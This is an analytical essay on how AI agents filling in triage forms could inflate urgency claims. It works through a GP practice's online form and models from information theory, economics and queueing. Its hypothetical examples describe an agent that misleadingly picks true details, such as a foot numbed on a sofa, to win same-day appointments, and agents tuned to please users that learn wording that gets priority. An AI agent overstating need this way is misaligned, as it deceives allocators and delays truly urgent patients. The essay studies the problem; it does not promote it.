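# Signal inflation in triage systems when many AI agents overstate need

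## Why triage depends on what claimants say, and what AI agents change

Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need help, so that scarce help reaches the most urgent cases first. Hospitals, ambulance services and housing offices all do some version of it, and much of the sorting relies on what people write or say about themselves before anyone has seen them. Such a system can fail through signal inflation, in which people in need, or AI systems acting for them, overstate that need more and more, until claims of urgency are of little use in deciding whom to help first.

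An online form at a family doctor's practice shows how this could happen. *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner-city practice in England with about 16,000 patients. The waiting room is quiet because the practice steers patients to a form, which they can fill in at home or a receptionist can fill in for them. Every request goes to the inbox of one triage doctor, or two on a Monday morning, who may deal with more than 300 in a day. Even the most highly trained doctors struggled with the pace, despite having a colleague on call as backup.

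Now suppose that each patient has an AI agent fill in the form. An agent, as Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in *Designing Loyalty*, runs on the same kind of language model as a chatbot but carries out tasks of several steps: the user sets the goal and the agent chooses the actions. One patient has had a sore back for three days and tells the agent to get an appointment today. Weeks ago the same patient mentioned a foot that had gone to sleep on the sofa. Back pain with numbness can point to a compressed nerve, which doctors treat as urgent, so the agent writes "back pain, with numbness in one foot". Both halves of that are true. The doctor, who has a minute or two for each form, offers a slot the same day. Forty other agents do the same for forty other sore backs, and somewhere among them is a patient whose nerve really is compressed and whose form reads like the rest. (The practice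 and its inbox are real, the agents hypothetical.)

NHS England's *Changes to the GP Contract in 2026/27* requires practices to deal the same day with any request they judge clinically urgent. They must reply to all other requests by the end of the next working day, but need not offer an appointment. Practices may not cap the number of online requests during core hours, so they cannot close the form to limit demand. NHS England's *Record GP access figures* (2026) reports that English practices received 8.6 million online requests in February 2026.

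### The terms

The triage doctor in this case is the allocator, meaning the person, office or program that decides who gets a scarce resource, or who gets it first. The patient is the claimant, the person whose need the form reports, regardless of who typed it. Each submission in the inbox is a self-report, a statement of need made by or for the claimant that the allocator has not yet checked. An urgent claim is a self-report that asks for the highest priority, whether or not the need is real.

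Overstating means reporting more need than the facts known to the claimant or the agent support. Claimants and agents can overstate by making false statements or by selecting true ones misleadingly, as in the sleeping foot example. Signal inflation occurs when overstating spreads until a given claim indicates less need than it used to. For example, "numbness" has inflated if two or three patients a week used to report it and now half of Monday's patients with sore backs do.

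Over-triage gives a case more priority than its true urgency warrants, and under-triage gives it less. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) explains that under-triage can let a condition worsen, while over-triage uses up scarce care and can expose people to unnecessary tests and treatments. In a full clinic, over-triaging one patient can also delay care for another, because a same-day slot given to someone with a sore back is no longer available to someone with a compressed nerve.

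### Why allocators rely on self-reports

Triage in a clinic relies on what patients say because examining everyone to decide whom to examine would use up the scarce appointments that triage is meant to save. NHS England's *Digitally enabled triage* describes the task as working out what support a patient needs, how quickly, and who should give it. A few typed lines are often enough to decide this for a repeat prescription, and sometimes for a suspected stroke.

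Claimants also know things the allocator cannot see, such as when the pain began, whether it is getting worse and what it stops them from doing. If the problem started last night, their medical record will contain none of this. Nguyen and colleagues point out that fully digital systems often lack the record as well, and then depend entirely on what the user enters. A form also leaves out the pauses, tone of voice and body language that a doctor would notice in person, which the health information site Patient.info gives as a reason for patients to write down what worries them. Patients interviewed for *How do primary care consultation dynamics affect the timeliness of cancer diagnosis* had to put their symptoms into words, by phone or on a form, before they could get past triage. Westgate Practice asks patients in its *Total Triage guidance 2026* (2026) to be "clear, concise and honest" because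 the doctors rely on what the form contains.

A housing officer reading applications from people about to lose their homes is in much the same position, and so is a benefits office ranking claims of hardship. Both can eventually check some of the facts, but they have to put the claims in order first.

### More claims, longer claims and overstated claims

Complaints about AI-written requests tend to run three problems together: there are more requests, they are longer, and they overstate.

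Volume is the simplest of these. When claiming gets easier, people who would once have given up or never started now make claims, and all of them may be honest. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) call this quantitative flooding in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, which collects cases of surging demand that officials or outside observers attribute to AI. The danger is that urgent cases sit unread. Staff at the practices studied in *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* argued that with unchecked demand, urgent problems and vulnerable patients would get lost among the requests.

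The length of requests is a separate burden. Schmitz and colleagues use "qualitative flooding" for requests that grow more complex, whether or not they grow more numerous. Letters of complaint to family doctors, though not triage requests, illustrate the problem. In LBC's *GPs receiving 20-page complaints from patients ‘generated by AI’*, the Medical Protection Society, which advises doctors on legal matters, describes letters of 20 pages or more in which the patient's concern is hard to make out.

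A single claimant can overstate need in a few words, such as "Crushing chest pain, started an hour ago." Unlike too many requests or overly long ones, this problem can't be solved with more reading time. A triage doctor with unlimited time to read would sort a thousand honest requests correctly and find the one line that matters in a 20-page letter, but still wouldn't know whether a patient who reports a numb foot really has one.

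These problems need different remedies. Limiting how many requests each person may send holds down volume but, as Schmitz and colleagues note, is unlikely to ease complexity. Software that summarises long forms will keep the exaggeration in the summary. More staff help with volume and complexity, but they help with overstatement only if the extra hours go into checking. The problems also make each other worse. *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI* (Pye, 2026) reports guidance from a local medical committee in Gloucestershire warning that AI tools can make a complaint longer than necessary and add untrue details, so that staff have to ring the patient to find out what happened. The more forms staff receive, the fewer of these calls they have time to make.

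### Overstating, sincere alarm and real needs put well

A claim can also be wrong without anyone trying to mislead. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekanın sağlık tavsiyelerine gerçekten güvenmeli misiniz?*, a Turkish newspaper article on medical advice from chatbots, describes how Abi, a woman in Britain, slipped on a walk and hit her back on a rock. ChatGPT told her that she had punctured an organ and must go to an emergency department immediately. She waited there for three hours, the pain eased, and she went home. An urgent request from Abi would have been sincere, but it would have taken up the same slot as a deliberate exaggeration, and the allocator could not have told them apart.

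The right response to overstated need depends on whether claimants believe what they say. A penalty for false claims may deter people who know they are overstating, but it does not help frightened people who believe their claims, and it may scare them out of asking for help. Some alarm is also reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a digital tool that cannot examine anyone, and may know nothing of the user's history, should lean toward caution in its advice. That caution will cause some over-triage.

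Agents blur the line between the two because the knowledge and the intention may belong to different parties. The patient with the sore back may have approved the form without reading it closely and may believe it is accurate, while the agent had the whole conversation about the sofa in its records. The definition of overstating covers this case because it refers to facts known to either the claimant or the agent. Deciding whom to blame is harder, but the doctor at the inbox doesn't need to do that.

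An AI agent can also convey a real need that the claimant would have described badly, as many people do. For *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026) interviewed patients with anxiety or depression. Some wrote little on the form because they did not know who would read it, and practitioners found it hard to judge whether they needed urgent care. Other people communicate better in writing than in speech. *Unintended consequences of online consultations* mentions deaf patients and people whose conditions make live conversation difficult. The Medical Protection Society, in its warning about 20-page letters, also grants that AI can help those whose confidence, language or health makes writing hard.

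An agent might ask the right question, learn that a patient's legs have been weak since Tuesday, and put that in the first line of the form, where the patient alone would have written "back still bad". This corrects an under-triage, but it also adds an urgent claim, which would look like inflation on a chart of the practice's workload. A rise in urgent claims therefore does not by itself show that anybody is overstating, because one also has to know how many of the claims were true.

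### What changes when agents write the claims

Patients have always been able to exaggerate, and people who write on others' behalf, such as lawyers and claims companies, have long known how to present a case. AI agents change the conditions for both in four ways.

The first is the effort and expense of making a claim. Tom Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, asked an agent whether the local property tax on his house was fair. He stopped it when he realised it could also research, write and submit an appeal, which he reckoned would have taken one click and cost about 12p. He argues in Computer Weekly's *Flood warning* that many public services stay viable because of friction, meaning the effort, delay, fees or paperwork that a system imposes on everyone who makes a claim. Friction is a crude filter that turns away many people with good claims, but it also made elaborate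 exaggeration tedious to write. An agent removes that tedium. It may also weaken the pull of conscience, if users feel less responsible for a sentence they did not type.

Agents can also learn which phrases win priority. Most patients fill in a triage form a few times a year and never find out which words got them seen. A language model may have learned published triage guidelines during training, and an agent with a memory can record which requests succeeded. If its developer tunes it toward outcomes that please users, it will tend to keep using wording that gets appointments, even if no one decided to deceive a clinic. Describing a real symptom in the right words is good advocacy and helps everyone, but using those words for a patient who doesn't have the symptom overstates need.

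A receptionist who fills in the form for a caller works for the practice and can see how busy the day is, whereas a patient's agent serves one user and cannot see the queue. Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies behind agents, particularly in fields like healthcare and finance, requiring them to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task. This responds to a reasonable worry that agents will quietly favour the company, but a perfectly loyal agent would still owe nothing to the other 299 patients in the inbox. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) lists appointment slots among the scarce resources that agents for well-resourced users might monopolise. The allocator may not know which claims came from agents, because an agent usually presents its user's own credentials and so appears to be the user.

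Finally, a few models write for millions of people, so many claims can change at once. Human tricks for getting past a receptionist spread slowly and unevenly by word of mouth, which gives doctors time to notice them. If an update to one popular model makes it mention numbness more readily, thousands of forms could change on the same morning, even if the agents never copy one another or agree on anything. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes a related effect, in which agents that received identical inputs and could not see each other's choices still crowded onto the same resource. Shared habits also have an advantage for the allocator, because a developer can correct all those forms at once by correcting the model.

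### From overstating to harm

In the practice with the full inbox, agents would report numbness for patients with ordinary sore backs. After seeing a run of these patients and finding nothing wrong with their nerves, the triage doctor would start to give less weight to every report of numbness, including the one from the patient with the compressed nerve.

The practice then tightens its checks. It might phone every patient who reports numbness, or have a nurse see them before it releases a same-day slot. Verification means checking a claim against evidence, before or after the claimant gets the resource. It takes staff time and usually adds friction for the claimant. A patient who cannot answer the phone at work, or who struggles in English, may drop out at this stage even though their need is real. An honest patient can thus be harmed twice, first when the doctor discounts a true claim and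 again when the practice asks for proof.

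## How overstating drains information from claims

A triage doctor who has seen a run of false reports of numbness is right to give the next one less weight, because it is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how many people overstate.

### A thousand claimants

Suppose that 1,000 people send in requests and 100 of them are truly urgent. All 100 say so. Of the other 900, a share x also claims urgency, and the allocator has nothing to go on except the claim. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that someone who claims urgency really is urgent:

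P(urgent | claim) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × x) = 100 / (100 + 900x)

The positive predictive value of urgent claims is the share of them that are truly urgent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have urgent needs and all 100 say so. If nobody else claims urgency, the value is 100%. If a tenth of the non-urgent people overstate, they add 90 false claims and the value drops to 53%. If half of them overstate, it drops to 18%. If everybody claims urgency, it is 10%, the same as the share of urgent people overall, so the allocator learns nothing from the claims.

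A practice with 100 same-day slots might pick at random among the people who claim urgency. As more non-urgent patients claim it, the number of truly urgent patients who get a slot would fall from 100 to 53, then 18, then 10.

Positive predictive value leaves out the people who say they can wait. When a tenth of the non-urgent people overstate, 810 others still make no urgent claim, and in this example the allocator can believe all of them. Mutual information, a measure from the mathematics of communication, takes in both groups. It is the amount by which reading the claim reduces the allocator's uncertainty about the need, on average. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

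H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A fair coin has an uncertainty of one bit. A claimant with a 10% chance of being urgent has 0.47 bits, less than the coin because "not urgent" is already a good guess. Mutual information is the uncertainty before reading the claim minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Since no doubt remains about the people who say they can wait, only the urgent claims count:

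Mutual information = H(0.1) − (share who claim urgency) × H(positive predictive value)

If a tenth of the non-urgent people overstate their need, 19% of all people in the system claim urgency. About half of them are truly urgent, so each claim of urgency leaves almost one bit of uncertainty. Subtracting this remaining uncertainty from the initial 0.47 bits gives the average information per person, 0.47 − 0.19 × 1.00 = 0.28 bits.

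| Non-urgent people who claim urgency | Urgent claims | Positive predictive value | Mutual information | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% | 0.47 bits | none |
| 1% | 109 | 92% | 0.42 bits | 10% |
| 10% | 190 | 53% | 0.28 bits | 40% |
| 50% | 550 | 18% | 0.09 bits | 80% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 10% | 0 bits | 100% |

The first tenth of the 900 non-urgent people to overstate destroy about 40% of the information in urgent claims, while the last half destroy only 20%. Even nine overstaters destroy a tenth of it. When nobody overstates, the allocator can be certain that an urgent claim is true, and a few false claims cast doubt on all 100 true ones. By the time half of the non-urgent people overstate, an urgent claim is already such weak evidence that more overstating makes little difference. An allocator who waits until overstating is common before acting will already have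 lost most of the information.

The example favors self-reports by assuming that every urgent person says so. Archer and colleagues found that some patients with anxiety or depression write very little on the form. Suppose ten of the 100 urgent people play down their need while a tenth of the others overstate theirs. The positive predictive value falls only from 53% to 50%, but the mutual information falls from 0.28 bits to 0.21. The extra loss arises because the allocator now thinks those ten urgent people can wait, along with 810 others.

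### When claims are free and nobody can check them

This arithmetic doesn't explain why x should be a tenth and not the whole 900. Economists have approached that question through cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver whose response to the sender's message affects them both. In every equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing course alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls into.

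When everyone overstates, precise claims fail, but vague ones can still be informative. Suppose patients' needs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each patient wants treatment fit for someone 10 points needier. If the doctor believed exact numbers, everyone would add 10. Now suppose patients can only say "mild" or "serious", and the doctor takes "mild" to mean below 30 and "serious" to mean above 30. The doctor then treats each group according to the middle of its range, which is 15 for "mild" and 65 for "serious". A patient at exactly 30 wants treatment fit for a 40, which is 25 points from either, and so doesn't mind which word to use. Patients below 30 prefer "mild", because "serious" would exceed what they want by more than "mild" falls short of it. The reverse is true above 30, so neither group has a reason to lie.

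The two words are informative only because people with small needs don't want the full treatment. If every claimant wanted 25 points more than their need warranted, the dividing line between them would fall to zero and everyone would say "serious".

Some requests to a doctor's practice look like the milder version. A person who wants a repeat prescription has no use for an examination this afternoon and will say so truthfully. Same-day appointments are different, because nearly everyone who wants to see a doctor would prefer to be seen sooner. If the doctor gave priority to anyone who wrote "urgent", and writing it had no downside for the patient, everyone would write it. The doctor would then learn nothing from the word and would ignore it. This is the bottom row of the table in the example of the thousand claimants, where mutual information is zero.

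### Exaggeration that a reader can subtract

Triage forms do carry information, so something must limit how much people overstate. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, extends Sobel and Crawford's model with a disincentive to lie that grows at an increasing rate as the lie gets bigger. It might be the risk of a penalty, the effort of falsifying something, or plain dislike of lying. Almost everyone in this model still exaggerates, but the reader can often work out the truth.

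If every patient adds two points to their score on a 0-to-10 pain scale, a doctor who knows this subtracts two and correctly treats a reported 6 as a 4. The patient gains nothing by exaggerating but can't safely stop, because the doctor would treat an honest 4 as a 2. Anyone who doesn't know the custom, or whose agent refuses to follow it, is therefore under-triaged.

How much people exaggerate depends on how much lying bothers them. Kartik's equation can be solved in a simple case, where the discomfort of lying grows with the square of the exaggeration and the disappointment of getting the wrong treatment grows with the square of the gap between what claimants want and what they get. Higher up the scale, the exaggeration approaches b/k, where b is how much more than their due claimants want and k is the weight of the discomfort of lying. If claimants want 10 extra points on a scale of 100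 and k is 1, most claims are almost 10 points too high. If AI agents halve k by writing the claims and relieving claimants of some of the guilt, the exaggeration approaches 20 points. A doctor who knew about the change could subtract 20 points instead of 10, but one who didn't would over-triage people until the pattern became obvious.

Overstating loses information at the top of the scale. When everybody adds two points on a scale that ends at 10, patients whose true pain is 8, 9 or 10 all report a 10, and a reader can't tell them apart by subtracting two. Kartik proves that some bunching at the top happens at any level of lying cost. As that cost approaches zero, the bunch spreads down the scale until it includes nearly everyone. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) found that a reader can fully decode inflated claims on a scale with no upper limit, because the neediest can always claim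 a little more. Even then, a reader who takes claims at face value overestimates need, as a locum doctor new to a practice might.

Many triage scales have only a few levels, so overstated claims bunch at the top, much as school grades do. That is where the allocator most needs to tell people apart. A practice could add a level above "urgent", but claimants would soon use that level too.

### When some people exaggerate more than others

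Readers can correct for exaggeration by subtracting the usual amount only if most people exaggerate by about the same amount. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study people who differ in both their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them by it, and their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push that action up. The reader sees only the result and can't tell which of the two produced it.

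One patient has a pain level of 7 and reports a 7. Another has a pain level of 4 but also reports a 7, because their agent knows what to write. The average exaggeration is 1.5 points, so a doctor who subtracts the average treats both as a 5.5, which is too low for the first patient and too high for the second. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise or gaming gets easier, observers learn more about people's ability to game and less about how they would act without an incentive to game. By this reasoning, a form that determines who gets a same-day slot would gradually become a test of who has the better agent.

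The second of their papers puts the idea into a formula that is easy to experiment with. In Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, a person's visible claim x is

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural claim, γ is the person's gaming ability, m is how easy such claims are to manipulate in general, and β is how strongly the allocator's decision responds to the claim. The allocator's own trust appears in the formula because people exaggerate more when it pays more.

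Suppose natural claims and gaming ability vary equally and independently, and m is 1. An allocator who takes claims at face value sets β to 1. Gaming then accounts for half of the variation in claims, so the allocator notices that they are poor evidence and cuts β to 0.5. Agents now gain less by exaggerating, so they do it less. Four-fifths of the variation then reflects real need, so claims deserve more weight than 0.5, and the allocator raises β again. β eventually settles at about 0.68, with gaming still accounting for roughly a third of the variation. If agents made claims twice as easy to manipulate, with m at 2, β would settle at 0.5 and gaming would account for half of the variation.

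That calculation assumes that agents leave the differences between people as wide as before, which may not be true. If everyone used equally capable agents that exaggerated by the same amount, γ would hardly vary and the allocator could go back to subtracting a standard amount, at least below the top of the scale. Correcting for exaggeration is harder when some patients have agents, others type for themselves, and the allocator can't tell which are which. Most allocators will face this mixture while adoption is uneven.

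### What AI did to cover letters

The models assume that claimants respond to incentives and that readers notice when claims become less informative. Job applications can test the second assumption, because AI suddenly made tailored cover letters much easier to produce. Writing one without AI takes time, and employers have tended to read it as a sign of a capable and interested applicant. The economist Michael Spence explained the general logic in 1973. A signal that is hard to produce is informative when it is easier to produce for people who have the desired quality than for people who lack it.

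*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses internal records from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid with a price and a short written proposal. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so like a doctor with a full inbox, they need a quick way to sort. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out midway through that period, in November 2022. In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button, and employers can't see who has used it.

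Galdin and Silbert measured how well a proposal fitted its job by having a language model score it on nine questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the worker has understood the goal of the task, and four concern general quality, such as clear English. The tailoring questions count double, and a proposal that nearly copies another by the same worker scores zero on all five. The final scale runs from 0 to 18. On a small subset, the model's scores differed from a human reader's no more than two human readers' scores differed from each other.

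Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $25.67. For jobs posted after late March 2024, it helped as much as lowering the bid by $14.85. Both figures are estimated from employers' choices among applications they had probably looked at. The average score meanwhile rose from 5.16 to 7.50, and proposals written with the site's own tool averaged 11.88.

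Employers lost interest even though they could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, since the scores spread out more than before. Among workers who got the job, a higher score went with a better chance of finishing it with a five-star rating before ChatGPT, but not afterwards. Time spent on an application continued to predict good work, but employers can't see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Among workers who used the site's tool, those who spent longer produced less tailored proposals.

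Applicants had spent an average of only about a minute and a half per application on the old signal. That was apparently enough to tell applicants apart when most wouldn't bother, which suggests that even a small saving of effort can undermine such a signal.

These findings compare two periods, and other things changed between them. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and AI may have altered the kinds of work that employers posted. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a structural model, a mathematical account of how workers and employers make decisions. They estimated it from data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market with no information in the proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

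Nobody has observed those two percentages in the real market. The simulation also removes the signal entirely, whereas real employers were still giving it some weight in 2024. Part of the effect comes from prices, because more able workers in the model tend to have higher costs and lose out when employers have little besides the bids to go on. Patients don't bid for appointments, so the 19% figure can't be used to estimate how many urgent cases a clinic would miss.

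Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the same site around the launch of its writing tool, using 5.5 million applications for programming and marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between the letter and the job description, which is cruder but doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private chats that the employer starts) fell by 51%, and the link with job offers fell by 79%. Both figures are changes in regression coefficients, which measure how much an applicant's chances rise with a given improvement in tailoring, after allowing for price and experience.

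Only about 17% of the letters after the launch came from the tool, yet the weight employers gave to all letters, including those people had written themselves, fell by half. This resembles the example of the thousand claimants, in which the first to overstate cause most of the loss of information. The comparison is loose because a regression coefficient doesn't measure information in bits, and because some workers were also using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

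Cui and colleagues offer an explanation that fits the muddled-information account. In their model, AI improves the letters of applicants who have access to it by a fixed amount, and employers don't know who has access. The employer therefore marks each letter down by that amount multiplied by the chance that AI helped to write it. Better letters are marked down more because they are more likely to have been written with AI, so an excellent writer without access loses the most. If everyone had access, the employer could subtract the full amount from every letter and the ranking would stay the same.

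Access to the tool seems to have raised a worker's chance of a callback by 0.43 percentage points from a base of about 7%, though the estimate is only weakly significant. The effect tapered off after two months, possibly because employers learned to recognise the style. Employers also gave about 5% more weight to workers' review scores when choosing whom to contact, which favours established freelancers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall hiring rate, although they call that result preliminary.

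Evidence from outside Freelancer.com points the same way, though it shows that readers don't always discount everything equally. *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments on cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially for weaker applicants, but this didn't lead to more interviews because the improvement was concentrated in the standard passages that recruiters care less about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they put more value on good letters written by people. Readers may keep relying on the parts of a message that are still hard to fake, if they can find them.

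Low-effort signals also have an advantage, because when candidates compete through effort that has no other use, most of that effort is wasted. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculate that in one class of winner-take-all contests with N candidates, the competition uses up (N − 1)/N of the value at stake, or 90% with ten candidates. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, workers as a group lose only 4% of their gains from the market, partly because they no longer spend time writing proposals. An allocator who restored the old signal by making claims laborious again would also bring back the waste.

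### From ability to need

The effort that went into a cover letter helped employers judge ability, because abler workers found it easier to write something specific. A triage form is supposed to signal need, but illness tends to make writing harder. A patient in severe pain, or one who struggles with written English, may find the form harder to fill in than a healthy person who would like an appointment. When AI removes that effort, a clinic may therefore lose less information than an employer did, and could even gain from clearer forms.

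A clinic risks losing the lying cost. The cover-letter studies provide little evidence about this because they measured tailoring, not truthfulness, and an AI-written letter can closely match a job description and still be entirely true. The studies are good evidence that readers discount a signal within months of it becoming easy to produce, but they provide no evidence that agents will invent or exaggerate symptoms.

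Employers on Freelancer.com could also fall back on review scores, which came from completed jobs and were much harder to fake than a cover letter. A triage doctor has no similar record to check when a patient reports that their leg went numb last night.

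## What overstating does to waiting times, and why it spreads

A doctor who can't check whether a patient's leg is numb still has to decide whom to see next. If the doctor goes by what patients claim, each patient who overstates pushes others back in line. Honest patients then wait longer, which gives them more reason to start overstating too. We can quantify both effects with a standard model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

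### Two lines and one doctor

Suppose a walk-in clinic has one doctor and two lines, one for patients who claim to be urgent and one for everyone else. After each consultation, the doctor takes the next patient from the urgent line, or from the ordinary line if the urgent one is empty. Within each line, the doctor sees patients in order of arrival. The doctor believes every claim and never interrupts a consultation to start another.

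Each consultation takes about 11 minutes. Patients arrive at random, nearly five an hour on average, which keeps the doctor busy 90% of the time. That share is the load, r = 0.9. The part of the load from patients who claim urgency is r1, so if 10% of patients claim it, r1 is 0.09.

A new arrival first waits for the doctor to finish with any patient already in the room. This wait averages half a consultation if the doctor is busy, and is zero for the one arrival in ten who finds the doctor free. The average over all arrivals, W0, is 5 minutes.

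With a single line, the arrival then waits for everyone already in it. If the average wait is W, serving the people ahead takes r × W on average, because that is how much work comes in during a wait of length W. So W = W0 + rW, which gives W = W0/(1 − r), or 50 minutes.

Patients in the urgent line need to count only the urgent patients ahead of them, so the same reasoning gives

W1 = W0 / (1 − r1)

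An ordinary patient waits for the patient in the room and the urgent patients already in line, which takes W1 in total. Then there are the ordinary patients who came earlier, and all the urgent patients who arrive later and overtake. Together those two groups add r × W2, so W2 = W1 + rW2, and

W2 = W0 / ((1 − r1)(1 − r))

Cobham published these formulas in 1954, and *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* (Oz, Shneer and Ziedins, 2020) applies them to patients. When r is 0.9, the ordinary wait is always ten times the urgent wait.

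### Who waits longer

As in the example of the thousand claimants, 10% of patients are truly urgent and all of them say so. A share x of the others overstate their need. The last column of the table shows how much time an ordinary patient could save by switching lines.

| Non-urgent patients who overstate (x) | Patients in the urgent line | Wait after an urgent claim | Wait without one | Time saved by overstating |
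|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 5.5 min | 55 min | 49 min |
| 10% | 19% | 6 min | 60 min | 54 min |
| 50% | 55% | 10 min | 99 min | 89 min |
| 90% | 91% | 28 min | 276 min | 249 min |
| 100% | 100% | 50 min | 500 min | 450 min |

The 500 minutes in the bottom row is how long a single honest patient would wait once everyone else had started to overstate. That patient would be seen only when nobody else was waiting.

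The average wait across all patients is 50 minutes in every row. When half of the non-urgent patients overstate, 55% of patients wait about 10 minutes and 45% wait about 99, which averages to 50. The doctor works at the same pace regardless of who is next, so any time one patient saves is added to other patients' waits. Chamberlain and Starobinski (2020), in *Social Welfare and Price of Anarchy in Preemptive Priority Queues*, derive the same result however patients are split between the two lines, provided that the doctor doesn't interrupt consultations and both groups need equally long ones. A clinic that tracked only its average wait would see no change as signal inflation increased.

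Overstating can do a lot of harm even when the average wait stays the same. If a minute's delay does ten times as much damage to a truly urgent patient as to anyone else, the total damage from waiting is about 73% higher when everybody overstates than when nobody does.

Truly urgent patients lose little at first. Their wait goes up by half a minute when a tenth of the others overstate, and by less than five minutes when half do, but the last tenth to join in adds 22 minutes. Information is lost fastest at the start, with the first tenth of overstaters destroying about 40% of it. Waits still rise slowly at first because a short urgent line can absorb quite a few people who don't belong there, even when the doctor can't tell who they are. The practice with only 100 same-day slots had no spare room, so its urgent patients lost out immediately.

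Honest patients with ordinary problems bear most of the harm from early overstating. Their wait rises from 55 minutes to 99 by the time half of the others overstate. They are also the least likely to complain that their case was urgent, so a clinic that watches for harm to urgent patients could miss the problem until very late.

### Why the gain grows

The time saved by overstating is the difference between the two waits. Since W2 is ten times W1, the saving is nine times W1, or

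45 / (1 − r1) minutes

As more people overstate, r1 rises and so does the saving. This is because people in the urgent line go ahead of everyone in the ordinary line, and delay them ten times as much as they delay each other. Haviv and Winter (2020), in *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue*, study customers who can pay for priority and call this pattern "follow the crowd". They also point out that priority gives no advantage if everyone buys it.

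Suppose each non-urgent patient dislikes overstating enough to wait up to 60 extra minutes to avoid it. If everyone is honest, overstating would save a patient only 49 minutes, so nobody does it. If 5% of the non-urgent patients overstate anyway, the saving rises to 52 minutes, and the rest still have no reason to copy them.

When about 20% of patients overstate, the saving reaches 60 minutes, which equals the lying cost. Above 20%, the saving exceeds that cost, so the remaining honest patients do better by switching. Each switch increases the saving for those still in the ordinary line, until nobody is left there. In principle the clinic could stay at exactly 20%, but one more overstater would move it towards universal overstating and one fewer would move it back towards honesty. Chamberlain and Starobinski find the same three equilibria, with only the two extremes stable, in a queue where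 people pay a fee for priority, which has the same role as the lying cost here.

AI agents could lead to widespread overstating at the clinic in two ways. They could make overstating so easy and guilt-free that patients would do it to save less than about 49 minutes. Honesty would then be unstable, because even the first patient to overstate would come out ahead. Or patients might still need to save 60 minutes before they would lie, but one popular agent, used by a quarter of the non-urgent patients, could overstate by default. Everyone else would then save about 64 minutes by overstating, so people who type their own forms would have reason to exaggerate too, even if they were as reluctant to lie as before.

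Returning to honest reporting is much harder. If the clinic restored the penalty for lying to 60 minutes after everyone had started to overstate, patients would keep overstating, because the first to report honestly would wait 450 minutes longer than the rest. The clinic would have to raise the penalty above 450 minutes, or get more than 80% of the non-urgent patients to start reporting honestly at about the same time. Developers might achieve that simultaneous change by correcting a few widely used models.

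When everybody overstates, a non-urgent patient waits 50 minutes, compared with 55 when everybody is honest. If lying is as bad for that patient as waiting another 60 minutes, the five minutes gained are far too little to make up for it, and the patient would gladly return to honesty if others did. But if agents remove the burden of lying entirely, the patient is five minutes better off. The one in ten patients who are truly urgent then bear the whole loss, and the other nine have no selfish reason to support reform.

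### A busier clinic tips sooner

The tipping point depends heavily on the load. If the same doctor were busy 80% of the time, overstating would save a non-urgent patient only 19 minutes when everyone else was honest. If patients would lie only to save more than 60 minutes, about 87% of the non-urgent patients would have to overstate before the rest had reason to follow, compared with 20% at a load of 90%.

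In the other direction, 2% more patients would be enough to make honesty unstable. The load would rise from 0.9 to about 0.918, and the first person to overstate would save 63 minutes instead of 49. So an increase in honest requests could be enough to set off overstating. Extra staff could prevent this by keeping the ordinary wait short.

### When some people mind lying more than others

Assuming that every patient would overstate for the same time saving makes the collapse look more abrupt than it might be. Suppose instead that patients have different thresholds, spread evenly from zero to four hours saved. Some people then overstate even in an otherwise honest clinic. The share settles at 27% because at that level overstating saves 65 minutes, and 27% of patients have a threshold below that.

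If agents make every patient a quarter less reluctant to lie, so that the most reluctant would wait up to 180 extra minutes to avoid it, the share who overstate settles at 48%. The clinic is worse off but still stable. If everyone's reluctance falls slightly further, so that the maximum is 175 minutes, the share keeps rising until everyone is in the urgent line, because the time saved by overstating is always enough to persuade more people.

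An allocator would see overstating rise slowly for a long time and might reasonably expect the slow rise to continue. The clinic also wouldn't recover when patients' reluctance to lie returned to its old range, because even the most reluctant patient would overstate rather than wait 450 minutes.

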